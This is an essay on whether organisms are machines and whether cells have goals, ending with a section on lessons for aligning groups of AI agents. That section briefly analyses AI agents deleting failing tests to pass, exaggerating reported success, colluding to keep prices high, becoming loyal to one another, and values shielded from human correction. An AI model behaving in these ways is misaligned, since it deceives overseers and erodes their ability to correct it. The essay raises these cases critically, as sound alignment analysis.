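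### Are organisms machines?

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argued in *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013) that a machine's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, whereas an organism acts to keep itself going. This is Kant's distinction between borrowed and intrinsic purpose. Nicholson connected it to how machines and organisms come into being. Workers make a car's parts before assembling them, but an oak's leaves and roots develop within the oak and depend on it.

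His later paper, *Is the Cell Really a Machine?* (2019), adds evidence from methods that follow individual molecules inside living cells. The fibres that support a cell constantly gain and lose molecules. Many groups of proteins that textbooks draw as fixed machines are loose assemblies whose members change. The proteins that carry cargo around the cell work amid violent random motion, and one molecule of ATP, their fuel, releases only about 20 times the typical energy of a random collision. Genetically identical cells in the same conditions often behave differently, partly by chance.

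This is good evidence that a cell is unlike a clock, but weaker evidence that it is unlike every possible machine. ATP synthase works amid the same random collisions, yet its stalk turns in one direction. Nicholson's argument about purpose is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on how steady or predictable the parts are. The Nature Institute's *Of Machines, Organisms, and Agency* makes the related argument that a machine carries forward the consequences of its original design, while an organism keeps changing the arrangement that determines what it will do next.

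Bongard and Levin (2021) reply in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* that such comparisons rely on an outdated idea of a machine. Engineers now make devices whose behaviour they cannot predict from the parts, so they have to study it by experiment, much as biologists study animals. Joshua Bongard, a roboticist, and Levin have helped make xenobots, small moving clusters of frog cells whose shapes a computer program selected.

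Their reply is effective against anyone who thinks machines must be rigid and predictable. It doesn't answer the argument about purpose, because a robot that has taught itself to walk still walks for the people who set it the task. Xenobots don't settle the question either. Engineers chose their shapes, but the cells grew and maintained themselves as any frog cells do, so Nicholson could say that the engineers only rearranged living material.

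Levin and Watson keep the vocabularies of both machines and agents. They begin with the puzzle that cells do things that seem very unlike what machines do, yet do them through chemical and electrical events that biologists usually interpret as machinery. In his *Noema* magazine essay *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin argues that both sides wrongly assume there is one correct account of what a living thing is. For him, calling something a machine or an agent is a proposal about which tools to use on it. On this view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat a body as a machine, but a psychotherapist should not.

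Levin asks critics of the machine metaphor to say what they mean by "machine" and how they would classify a being made half of human cells and half of circuitry. He also asks why mutation and selection should be able to make minds if engineers can't. If the critics mean only that life differs from the machines people have built so far, he largely agrees, but he doesn't expect that to stay true for long.

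The essay has the same tension as Levin's earlier work, though. He writes that he has staked his laboratory's work on taking the existence of goals in cells and tissues seriously. But if using words like "goal" is only a way of proposing how to work with something, his experiments can support only that way of working, not the claim that the goals exist.

### Organisms that make themselves

Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth*, a 2026 text based on a talk in Vienna, gives a more detailed account of the difference that Nicholson describes. He divides the work of a cell into three processes that depend on one another:

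- Enzymes join amino acids into chains.
- The chains fold into working proteins, which requires the right acidity and concentrations of chemicals inside the cell.
- Proteins in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what goes in and out.

A cell takes in food and energy from outside, but it makes everything that keeps its own processes running. Jaeger calls this organisational closure, and it closely resembles Mossio and Moreno's closure of constraints. Closure is more than feedback, which only regulates existing processes. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room's temperature but doesn't make its own sensor.

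Jaeger defines a machine as any physical system whose functions a universal Turing machine could simulate perfectly. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any step-by-step procedure. He thinks organisms fall outside this definition because the processes in a cell define one another, so he says no one can list in advance everything a cell might do.

A toy model shows that circular dependence isn't enough to support this conclusion. Let *P* be the presence of working proteins and *M* the presence of the right conditions for folding. Old proteins wear out at each step, so the cell has to replace them:

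*P* (next) = *P* and *M*

*M* (next) = *P*

If both parts of the loop are present at the start, they sustain each other, but if either is missing, both are gone within two steps, which illustrates what Jaeger calls life's starting problem. Yet a computer can easily simulate this loop. Jaeger's example of a harmless circular definition is "the biggest fish in the pond", which defines a fish by referring to a group that includes it, though the fish can still be identified by weighing.

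Jaeger can reply that a real cell may do things that no programmer included in the list of variables. He attributes a proof of this limit to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, though he also calls it a conjecture and admits it has caused much controversy. He accepts that cells obey the known laws of physics. A detailed enough simulation of a cell's molecules should therefore include its new abilities, even if nobody had listed them, unless physics can't be computed. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, raise that possibility but don't develop it.

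The argument that organisms make themselves is stronger, because even a perfect simulation of a cell would make no proteins. As Jaeger told Sheffield, nobody gets wet under a simulated waterfall. He also argues that a computer could not escape this limit by controlling the factory that makes its parts, since something else would have to make the factory. But in the 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could avoid this regress. It would contain a builder and a coded description of itself. The builder would use the description to make another machine, then copy the description into it. Nobody has built a machine that does all this from raw materials, so Jaeger is right about present technology, but Levin concedes roughly the same point.

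Organisational closure gives Jaeger an answer to Levin's question about hybrids. A person with an artificial leg is still an organism, and the leg is a machine part because the person's body didn't make it and can't repair it. Dialysis is harder to classify, because a machine outside the body helps maintain the conditions that every cell needs. The patient is still alive, so closure probably has to come in degrees, which is closer to Levin's view than Jaeger might accept.

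### Choosing what matters

Jaeger and colleagues think organisms can also pick out what matters to them, which no algorithm can do. They call this ability relevance realization. An organism needs it before it can solve a problem, because the world contains far more than any creature could respond to. An algorithm works in a "small world", where its rules already define what counts as a problem. Relevance realization depends on having something at stake, which an organism has because it must keep making itself to survive.

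To calculate *K*, Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of intelligence, somebody must first list the states, the possible moves and the goal. Jaeger thinks drawing up that list is the part that most needs explaining.

It is less clear that a single bacterium does this. Jaeger told Sheffield that a bacterium goes for sugar and avoids toxins "very mechanistically", and that its preferences change only occasionally, as its lineage evolves. If natural selection fixed long ago which chemicals matter to *E. coli*, an individual cell may live in a fairly small world too. Jaeger could reply that sugar still matters to the bacterium because it dies without food, but that repeats the argument from self-making and is not evidence of a second ability.

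Jaeger and colleagues cite Levin's work as a particularly strong example of computationalism, the view that agency and cognition are kinds of computation. They object that it treats the difference between living and non-living things as a gradual increase in complexity. This is accurate about Levin's scale of persuadability, which runs from a clock through a thermostat to a dog without a break where life begins. The computationalist label fits him less well, since he says in the *Noema* essay that no algorithm fully captures living things, or even machines.

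This leads Levin to conclusions that Jaeger finds absurd. Sheffield records Jaeger's complaint that Levin has credited sorting algorithms, simple procedures for putting lists in order, with thinking and experience. Jaeger says such a result should make a scientist question the assumptions behind it. Levin thinks that even simple algorithms have unexpected abilities, which people overlook because they assume they already understand what they have built. Surprising behaviour in an algorithm would support Levin's claim about unexpected abilities, but it would not show that the algorithm experiences anything.

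Jaeger has also attacked Levin in a blog post, "Why TAME is lame". According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), the post accuses Levin of exaggerating the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Footnotes2Plato replies that results from Levin's laboratory justify further tests. How much bioelectric fields matter is a question about evidence, which choosing the right metaphor for a cell won't answer.

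In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger describes each cell as an active process with an agenda of its own, not a mindless mechanism. He and Levin therefore agree that cells are agents and disagree mainly about whether thermostats and algorithms are too. But Jaeger's account, like Mossio and Moreno's, gives no obvious reason to think that a strip of flatworm has the goal of making a head.

### What success proves

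When a metaphor leads to a successful prediction, we learn that the thing it describes has the feature the prediction relied on. Noji's filament showed that part of ATP synthase turns as an axle does. Axles usually have designers, but the experiment didn't show that the enzyme had one. The mouse experiments showed that *Igf2* has different effects depending on which parent it came from, and the worm experiments showed that some cells need particular genes in order to die. Biologists can now describe all these findings without the metaphors that helped produce them.

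A metaphor's success in biology doesn't show that it is literally true. The machine, program and agent metaphors have all succeeded, but they conflict with one another. A machine's purpose comes from its maker, and a program has no interests of its own, but a selfish gene is described as acting for itself, sometimes in ways that harm the body. The history also makes metaphors in general look more useful than they are, because people remember the ones that led to useful research.

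Levin concludes that science has only metaphors, some better than others. This goes too far, because the stalk of ATP synthase literally turns. Crick's code was also wrong, not just a less useful way of talking than Nirenberg's, because it ruled out UUU as a codon and UUU turned out to be one.

The idea of a stored target also helped Levin's group find the hidden-pattern flatworms. These worms show that a lasting internal change can affect what a worm later grows, but they don't show that its tissue compares its shape with a target.

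## Can the claim that cells have goals be tested?

Experimenters could look for a stored target in a flatworm. Some critics think this is the exception, and that most talk of goals in creatures without brains doesn't change what anyone should expect to see. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and his colleague Richard Gawne argue this in *Biological agency* (2025), which calls the idea "a concept without a research program".

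### Mechanism, selection and nothing left over

DiFrisco and Gawne use "biological agency" to mean an organism's capacity to pursue goals and determine its own activity in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that nothing fits this description.

People can set themselves almost any goal, such as winning a game, and can tell an experimenter what it is. Because a fern can't report a goal, we have to find out what its behaviour is for by asking which outcomes helped its ancestors leave descendants. Intuition is a poor guide to this. Males of *Antechinus*, a group of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they damage their livers, bleed internally and soon die. Only a count of offspring could show whether this seemingly self-destructive behaviour is adaptive. Selection can also explain behaviour that no longer helps an animal. Some insects lay their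 eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, because seeking shiny surfaces helped their ancestors.

DiFrisco and Gawne say that without selection as a guide, the same behaviour fits many goals. An observer can say that a stem cell's goal was to become a muscle cell if it becomes one, or to die if it dies. A goal can explain an outcome only if it is linked to something else detectable in the system.

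They also dispute the claim that agents need a special kind of explanation because the whole influences its parts. A neuron's ion channels change its voltage, for example, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. Biologists learned this by changing one thing and measuring another, as they do with any mechanism. Switching between behaviours doesn't require a chooser either. A heated fluid can switch between patterns of flow, as *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose.

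DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody can test whether an organism as a whole controls its parts, because nobody can change the whole without changing a part. Researchers can alter a small group of brain cells to learn what controls a mammal's daily rhythm, but that tests the effect of those cells rather than of the whole animal. Saying that tissue has the goal of healing a wound doesn't help either, since it doesn't predict when healing will go wrong and produce a tumour. In their view, chemical signals and feedback explain how a wound closes, and selection explains why the feedback works as well as it does. They conclude that this leaves nothing for agency to explain, and they find no evidence that the concept could advance experimental research.

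DiFrisco and Gawne seem right to demand something detectable besides the outcome. Their view that a flatworm's goals are simply adaptations is harder to apply to the two-headed worms. Selection presumably never favoured two heads, yet pieces of these worms reliably grow them. DiFrisco and Gawne could compare this to the eggs on the car, as an evolved mechanism that has gone wrong. That explains well where the mechanism came from, but one-headed and two-headed worms have the same ancestors, so a biologist who wants to predict what a worm will grow after the next cut has to measure its present state.

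### Agency as something to explain

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accuses these critics of a category error. He admits that some advocates of agency say mechanisms can't explain it, but others, including him, use the word for something that mechanisms and selection produce. He compares agency to photosynthesis. It would be odd to ask what photosynthesis explains that light absorption and the movement of electrons don't, because photosynthesis is the process they make up. Levin and Resnik side with Ball here, since they say every goal-directed activity will turn out to have a physical mechanism.

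Ball also thinks that selection explains too little. It can explain why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, which depends on how hungry the fox is, whether it has cubs to look after, and how likely it seems to succeed. This is true, but DiFrisco and Gawne expect mechanisms, not selection, to explain such details. The remaining dispute is whether a general theory of agency, covering both foxes and single cells, would help. Biologists can measure photosynthesis by the oxygen a leaf gives off, but they have no comparable measure of agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (July 2026), an essay sympathetic to the idea, concedes that no such theory really exists yet. The researcher Henry Potter tells the magazine that the main task is to develop ways to measure different dimensions of agency.

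Ball grants that it is hard to say how we can ascribe a goal to an organism that never reaches it. His most useful answer starts from the fact that cells find and repair mistakes when they copy DNA. He argues that there can be no mistakes without a goal. Biologists can identify the standard here even when the cell makes an inaccurate copy, because the old strand of DNA serves as a template for the new one. To make an equally good case for a flatworm, Levin would need to find what sets the standard for the worm as the old strand does for the new one.

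The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh offered a separate defence in 2022. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its own structure and activity as conditions change. They argued that studying agency could fill gaps left by gene-focused research, including how traits develop, what offspring inherit besides genes, and where new traits come from. For example, two plants with the same genes may grow different roots in wet and dry soil, so the genes alone can't explain the difference.

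DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can simply include the soil in the mechanism. They already do this with stem cells, which develop differently depending on signals from the surrounding tissue. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for this kind of flexibility. Sultan told the magazine that her critics had misunderstood her. She says that by agency she means a physical outcome of natural processes, which involves no conscious desire and can be tested empirically.

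Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes a question that a theory of agency might answer. An organism whose surroundings become hotter or saltier could protect its internal conditions, change its surroundings back, or move away, and no general theory predicts which it will do. No theory of agency has yet met DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge, but one would if it could predict this for species that its authors had never studied and a model without agency couldn't.

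### From organisms to tissues

Most of this debate is about whole organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne's argument about mechanisms applies to tissues with little change, because a tissue's voltage pattern and its ion channels influence each other much as voltage and ion channels do in a neuron. Their argument about selection applies less directly, because selection favours flatworms that regrow their heads. If selection gives regrowth a goal, that goal would seem to belong to the worm rather than to its tissues.

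Sultan and her colleagues' definition also fits organisms better than tissues, since most tissues can't maintain themselves outside a body. Bourrat and Barron call it a "metonymic fallacy" to credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. This criticism applies to a tadpole's jaw, which isn't an organism, but only partly to Levin's flatworms, because a fragment that survives alone and grows into a complete worm is arguably an organism already.

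Even someone who thinks that all cells are agents can deny that a tissue is acting as an agent when it builds a body part. Newman and colleagues count a slime mould's path through a maze as agency, because it involves choices. They don't count the formation of segments in a bird embryo, which they regard as automatic, or the way embryonic cells sort themselves by stickiness, which they compare to a ball rolling down a slope. For them, an agent can respond to the same situation in more than one way, and not merely by chance. Worms with a hidden two-headed pattern respond to a cut in more than one way, but it is hard to see how an experiment could distinguish a worm's choice from chance or from an undiscovered cause.

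The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects, in Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims's summary, that the same feedback model can fit a microbe's behaviour and an animal's without including their evolutionary relationship. The objection applies to tissues too, since a single feedback equation could describe a regenerating tissue, a hungry rat and a thermostat. This is a serious problem for the claim that a tissue has a simpler form of what the rat has, but not for the control-theory reading, which already includes thermostats.

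Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims take Figdor's point seriously but think that sweeping scepticism is premature. They compare basal cognition with the study of how development evolved. Biologists never agreed on what "development" means, and some deliberately applied the term to more organisms than usual to correct for a narrow focus on a few. They still learned a great deal. The comparison also gives reasons for caution. Researchers need to rule out separate evolution and check whether some lineages lost an ability or have a unique version of it. Biologists also once hoped that a few master genes would explain development, but that proved too simple. Just as shared *Hox* genes don't explain why animals look so different, finding feedback everywhere wouldn't explain why a dog can plan a route and yeast can't.

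### Untestable, false or redundant

Critics often fail to distinguish three charges: that goal claims are untestable, that they are false, and that they add nothing to a mechanistic explanation. These charges are hard to combine, because an experiment can't refute an untestable claim, and a claim that adds nothing to the explanation may still be true.

Some definitions make goals untestable. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (2017) defines a goal as "the situation towards which the agent's action leads". Taken literally, this means no agent can fail to reach its goal. Levin and Resnik avoid this problem, since they say a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries. But they also list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence to morality, and deny that goal-directedness has a strict definition. If a tissue lacks one of these characteristics, a supporter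 can point to another. They do require at least some persistence and plasticity, which a chunk of granite lacks. But the Levin Lab is willing to credit a bowling ball with a tiny goal, which makes it less clear what the wider theory rules out.

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, proposes delayed gratification as a sign of goals. A system shows it by giving up a short-term gain on the way to something better. This sign doesn't depend only on the outcome, and it would exclude a marble that only ever rolls downhill. But a fast marble can roll over a bump into a deeper dip, so experimenters would have to show that a system takes detours when it needs them and not otherwise.

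Levin and Resnik reply to the redundancy objection that explaining a tissue only by its electrical connections would be like denying that computer programs exist and describing only the flow of electrons. This is a good answer to someone who rejects everything above the level of chemistry, but DiFrisco and Gawne accept causes such as cell voltage and tissue stiffness. The case for programs is also stronger because programmers can read a program and check that the computer is running it. For a tissue, the equivalent would be to read the target before the tissue reaches it.

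Fulda sets two conditions for a scientific account of agency, which he calls causal location and explanatory indispensability. A stored target would meet the first because it would be one of the causes of growth. Whether it meets the second depends on whether describing the mechanism that stores the target already counts as explaining growth by a target. Once engineers have described a thermostat's dial, for example, saying that the thermostat has a target adds nothing, but only because the description already includes the target.

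So the charges apply differently to the four readings of "this tissue has a goal":

| Reading | Can a result count against it? | What would make it false? | What does it add to the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Only after supporters say which facts give an animal its goals | The tissue lacks those facts | A claim that tissues and animals are alike |
| Control-theory | Yes | The tissue doesn't use feedback to return to the state | Nothing, once biologists have described the feedback |
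| Observer-relative | Yes, after someone fixes the purpose, the tools and the measure of effort | Another description predicts and controls the tissue better | A more convenient description |
| Heuristic | Yes, but slowly | Thinking about goals doesn't help researchers find mechanisms | Ideas for experiments |

### Did the goal view predict its discoveries?

Levin defends goal talk mainly by pointing to its results. Levin and Resnik say that anyone can tell a story in terms of molecules after a discovery, and that ways of thinking should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. They credit their own discoveries to applying ideas from the study of minds to cells and tissues.

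A discovery supports the goal view most strongly if that view predicted it and rival views didn't. It supports the view much less if thinking about goals only prompted the experiment, or if ordinary control theory gave equal reason to expect the result. The table applies this test to Levin's main examples.

| Discovery | Relation to the goal view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frog embryos grew extra eyes after a change in voltage | Prompted | A trigger can start a complex process that has no target |
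| Adult frogs regrew much of a leg after one day of treatment | Prompted | The goal view doesn't specify which drugs to use |
| Normal-looking flatworms carried a hidden pattern | Prompted | A target of two heads doesn't explain why only 23% grew them |
| Flatworms regrew heads that tolerate barium | Equally expected from control theory | Each cell could be restoring its own voltage |
| Different ion channels produced the same anatomy | Equally expected from control theory | Cells may respond to the voltage, whichever channel produces it |
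| Simulated gene networks showed conditioning | Predicted by treating them as learners | A network can learn without having a goal |
| Newt kidney tubules kept their width when their cells were enlarged | Already known | Gerhard Fankhauser described this in the 1940s |

In 2012 Levin's group reported that changing the voltage of certain cells could make a frog embryo grow eyes in its gut or tail. Levin and Resnik contrast this simple trigger with trying to control the many genes and cells needed to build an eye. But in 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory had made flies grow extra eyes on their wings and legs by switching on a single gene. Researchers who focused on genes had therefore already found a simple trigger for an eye without supposing that the tissue had a goal.

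To regrow the frog leg, the experimenters used five drugs chosen for effects such as reducing inflammation and encouraging nerves to grow. The new leg developed several toes, but they had no bones. If the tissue had a complete leg as its target, something must have stopped it from getting there, and the goal view alone doesn't explain what.

In these cases, the goal view predicted nothing contrary to what control theory would lead us to expect. It still prompted many experiments, which is an achievement and is what we should expect if the heuristic reading is right. But goal talk can also mislead researchers. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker bees. Biologists once thought the workers' role was to serve the queen, so they missed that the workers collectively control her.

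Levin and Resnik say that it takes decades to see whether an approach is fruitful. A quicker comparison would be to give two teams the same data on an unfamiliar tissue and ask one to model it with goals and the other without. Both would publish their predictions before anyone did the experiment, so that failures would be recorded as well as successes.

### An experiment that could fail

One experiment bears directly on whether flatworms detect missing parts. In 2017 Samuel LoCascio, Sylvain Lapan and Peter Reddien removed only a flatworm's eye and found that its stem cells did not make new eye cells any faster. The eye still grew back, because the stem cells kept supplying eye cells at the usual rate and fewer cells died in the growing eye. Large head wounds sped up the production of eye cells, even when they left the eyes intact. The stem cells therefore seemed to respond to the wound,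 not to the missing eye.

A short equation shows how an eye can return to its normal size without any comparison. Let *N* be the number of cells in the eye, *p* the number added each day and *m* the fraction that die each day:

d*N*/d*t* = *p* − *mN*

The eye stops growing when deaths equal new cells, which happens at *N* = *p*/*m* cells, where *p* is the number of new cells a day and *m* is the fraction of cells that die each day. With made-up rates of ten new cells a day and 5% dying, this gives 200 cells, though that number isn't stored anywhere. After someone removes the eye, the new eye reaches half the old size in about 14 days and 95% of it in about 60.

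Levin could reply that an eye is only one part, and that the target concerns the whole body. In the experiment already suggested for two-headed worms, researchers would temporarily stop a middle piece from regrowing one of its heads. This could test the reply if they decided in advance what would count as failure. The rival model is the two-way switch, in which the voltage at an end of the worm matters only when that end is wounded.

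The experimenters should remove the block only after the wound has closed. They should then nick the side of each piece, away from both ends, because Levin says that such memories can stay latent until an injury. Neither model was designed to fit this situation, and their predictions differ. The switch model predicts that the nick will heal and the end will stay headless. The goal reading predicts that the missing head will grow, although nobody has cut that end again.

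The experiment would need two controls. First, pieces from ordinary worms should get the same block at the tail end and the same nick, to check that the treatment doesn't create extra heads by itself. Second, the experimenters should cut the headless ends again after the waiting period. If heads then grew, the earlier failure to grow them couldn't be explained by a lasting block or by the loss of the two-headed pattern.

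Supporters of the goal reading would have to state in advance how many pieces should replace the head, and by when. If they predicted at least 10% within a month and were right, the chance that none of 60 pieces would replace it in that time would be at most 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Zero replacements would therefore be strong evidence that the tissue doesn't correct the body toward a stored two-headed target. If many pieces replaced the head, the simple switch model would be wrong, though a more complicated mechanism without a stored target might still explain the result.

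If the result were zero, supporters would have to accept that this tissue lacked this goal, though no single experiment could show that no cell has a goal. If supporters said instead that the tissue's real goal had been to keep one head until the next cut, they would be choosing the goal to fit the outcome, which DiFrisco and Gawne say they can always do.

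## Which lessons for aligning groups of AI systems need cells to have goals?

If the worms in that experiment never regrew the missing head, Levin would lose his clearest example of a stored target. But much of the advice that he and others draw from cells for builders of artificial intelligence (AI) might still hold. This advice bears on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Some of it applies to groups of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can pass work to one another.

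One way to check is to restate each lesson without words such as "goal", "want" and "care". If the argument still works, the lesson depends only on a mechanism, and it doesn't matter whether cells have goals. If the argument works only when something compares the present state with a setpoint, the lesson depends on feedback control. If it works only when the parts really want something, the lesson depends on cells literally having goals. Levin should not object to this test, since he already lets readers set aside his claims about minds.

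Four of the lessons come from Pezzulo and Levin, who are mainly interested in making machines more capable, not safer. They want parts to share signals so that each responds to the state of the whole. They warn that a collective must keep its parts from defecting. They suggest that engineers specify an outcome for the group and let competent parts find the means. They also describe wholes with goals that none of the parts has. Astonishing Labs, which funds Levin's laboratory, also hopes to work on AI inspired by biology.

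Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues (2022) add in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* that an agent becomes more intelligent and more compassionate as it cares about more things. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, posted online as mlevin77, Levin argues that systems have motivations their designers did not give them.

| Lesson | Without goal words | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Each part's behaviour changes with the state of the group | A mechanism |
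| Suppress defectors | Parts that spread at the group's expense become common unless something stops them | A mechanism |
| Specify outcomes and leave the means to the parts | Parts keep correcting their work until it meets a standard | Feedback control |
| Expect goals that belong to the group | The group returns to a state that no member stores | Feedback control |
| Widen what an agent cares about | A system responds to the condition of more beings, for better or worse | The literal reading, and the premise that larger goals are kinder |
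| Expect motivations nobody designed | Systems do things that nobody expected | A mechanism for the warning, the literal reading for "motivation" |

### Signals and outcomes

When something injures a cell, calcium can surge inside it and spread to its neighbours through gap junctions. Doctor and colleagues point out that nothing in the calcium shows which cell it came from, so the neighbours react as though they had been injured themselves. They argue that connected cells cooperate because a cell that harms its neighbour soon suffers the same effects. This argument doesn't require cells to have goals, only that signals reach every part of the system and that the parts respond to them. Engineers could arrange this by giving AI agents a shared memory.

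Missing labels have a drawback, though. Doctor and colleagues note that a cell can't distinguish a record of its own past from a false one that a neighbour passed on. Suppose each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance each day of writing a false entry into the shared memory, and all of them act on whatever they find there. The chance that a false entry misleads the whole group that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Labels would help people trace the mistake, so engineers may do better not to copy cells here.

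Specifying an outcome is useful when nobody can foresee every step. When Levin's group added ion channels to only a few cells of a frog embryo, those cells recruited untreated neighbours to help build an extra eye. Pezzulo and Levin compare the treatment to a prompt for an eye that leaves the details to the tissue. Similarly, someone might ask AI agents for a program that passes certain tests. The agents would run the tests, change the code and run them again. Engineers can build this kind of feedback control, which compares results with a target, into AI systems whether or not tissues make such a comparison.

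Agents could also pass by deleting any tests that fail, because the request doesn't rule that out. A new group of agents lacks the evolutionary history of a frog's cells, in which selection removed many harmful ways of building an eye. The biological example works partly because that history set limits that the experimenters never had to state.

Pezzulo and Levin also recommend that machines protect their core goals from change, as organisms do. Stated without the word "goals", the recommendation is to store some values where new information can't easily overwrite them. If those values are wrong, this protection would make it harder for people to correct the machine.

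### Cancer without goals

Levin describes cancer as what happens when cells lose touch with the body's goals. Pezzulo and Levin think "robot cancer" is not a problem for now because engineers mostly build machines from parts with very little autonomy, though they think this could change. Their reasoning applies better to the transistors in a computer than to AI agents in a group, which choose many of their own steps.

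The analogy with cancer needs only a conflict between what helps a part spread and what helps the group. Suppose a program manages 1,000 AI agents and, after each round of work, copies them in proportion to the success they report. One agent exaggerates its success by 10%, and its copies do the same. The ratio of exaggerators to honest agents after *n* rounds is about

*r*(*n*) = 0.001 × 1.1ⁿ

The exaggerators outnumber the honest agents after 73 rounds. None of them needs to want copies of itself, or to have any aim beyond the task. If an inspector removes a fraction *a* of the exaggerators in every round, the 1.1 in the formula becomes 1.1 × (1 − *a*), and their share shrinks if *a* is above about 9%.

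A similar conflict can arise when nobody copies the agents. Suppose they share a fixed amount of computing power, and each requests more when its work falls behind. The requests slow all the agents down, so they fall further behind and request more. Each agent is using feedback control, but their combined requests defeat the purpose of the system.

The warning holds even if cells have no goals, but the case for Levin's remedy, reconnecting the defectors, is weaker. Reconnection might help if an agent has defected because it lost contact with the group. But if exaggerators spread because the manager rewards exaggeration, better communication won't stop them, and it might help them learn which reports earn the most copies. The manager has to check the results or change how it rewards agents. The biological evidence doesn't clearly favour reconnection either, since blocking gap junctions in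 Levin's tadpoles reduced the number of tumours.

Suppressing defectors also has a drawback, as the frog eyes illustrate. Pezzulo and Levin say that before cells can start an extra eye, they must overcome their neighbours' defences against cancer, which resist unexpected instructions. A group of AI agents that removed every unusual member would likewise lose any member that had noticed a mistake all the others were making.

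### Goals that belong to the group

Pezzulo and Levin say we count an embryo as one thing because its cells are aligned. The cells merge into a collective with memories and preferences that none of them has alone. If the same can happen to AI agents, checking each agent separately would not be enough to ensure the group is safe.

For this warning to apply, a group must restore some state after a disturbance, but it doesn't need a group mind. Two shops, for example, might use pricing programs that follow the same rule. If the rival cuts its price, the program cuts its own further for a week, then returns to the old price as long as the rival does too. Each program could be harmless beside an ordinary competitor, but together they would keep prices high. If someone forced one price down, both would soon return to the old level, though neither program contains an instruction to keep prices high.

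Direct evidence of this kind from AI agents would make the comparison with cells unnecessary. Experimenters could disturb a condition the group seems to hold steady, replace the members one at a time with fresh copies, and see whether the group still restores that condition. Repeating the test with a group whose members couldn't communicate would show whether the effect came from their interaction or from a habit they all shared. Pezzulo and Levin recommend similar methods for studying machine intelligence, including perturbation, robustness tests and controls for simpler explanations. If the group passed, its owners would have reason to worry even if every claim about flatworms were wrong.

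### Are larger goals kinder?

Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between a system's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and achieve that relief. They use "goal" in the engineer's sense, so even a bacterium has some care by their definition. An agent's care grows when it starts to respond to others' stress as well as its own.

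Their model for this is the bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to seek awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Because the vow has no limit in space or time, Doctor and colleagues give the bodhisattva an infinite cognitive light cone. They call the vow a practical design principle for AI and advise people to create only beings with a large capacity for compassion. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, cites their work, so the idea has reached the alignment literature.

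A simple formula shows what the size of the cone leaves out. Let *s* be the agent's own stress and *o* the total stress of everyone else, and suppose the agent acts to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = *s* + *w* × *o*

The agent tries to relieve other people's stress if *w* is positive, ignores them if *w* is zero, and tries to make them worse off if *w* is negative. A helper and a tormentor may have to monitor the same people over the same distances for the same length of time, so their cones can be equally large. Safety depends on the sign of *w*, which the cone doesn't show.

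Doctor and colleagues anticipate this objection. They imagine somebody who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for his own pleasure. They answer that his ambitions are smaller than they look, because one person's desires are limited and fairly predictable, whereas a bodhisattva must learn the needs of countless different beings. Even if his desires are limited, they can still lead to a very large plan. A ruler who wants only to be safe might try to control everyone, because anyone could become a threat.

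Their harder case is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants nothing for himself and tries to stop every being from awakening. Doctor and colleagues reply that Māra only wants things to stay as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than endless improvement. But keeping things the same can be demanding when others are trying to change them, just as a jailer has to respond to every new escape plan. Even if Māra's cone were somewhat smaller, it could still be far larger than that of an ordinary kind person.

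Another problem is that if stress is the gap between people's lives and their hopes, an agent can relieve it by improving their lives or by lowering their hopes. Doctor and colleagues do not have in mind an AI system that scores well by persuading everyone to expect less, since their bodhisattva wants beings to flourish. But then the agent is safe because of the idea of flourishing, not because of the size of its goal.

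They also say that making the vow is enough to extend an agent's care without limit. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that an agent cares about whatever it spends energy on despite obstacles, since a language model can print the vow in a second. Before relying on the model, people would want to know whether it keeps helping when helping is difficult and nobody is checking. They would need evidence of real concern, or at least of something that reliably has the same effects.

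Cells provide little support for this lesson. Doctor and colleagues' example is the connected cell, whose "self" has grown to include the tissue. Connecting cells is an example of care growing only if cells literally care about something. Even if they do, their care stops at the edge of the body, and immune cells will attack a transplanted kidney that would save the patient's life. A group of AI agents could likewise become loyal to one another without becoming kinder to people.

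### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin cites work on living cells and a computer study, *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), as evidence for unprogrammed motivations. When a computer sorts a list, one central program normally moves all the items. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers its own rule for moving, and called the numbers cells.

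Zhang and colleagues adapted three standard sorting algorithms. In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own value is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own value is larger. In insertion sort, a cell moves only to the left, and only once the cells there are in order. In selection sort, a cell can jump to a distant position if the cell there has a larger value. In some runs, they froze one to three cells, which then couldn't move by themselves.

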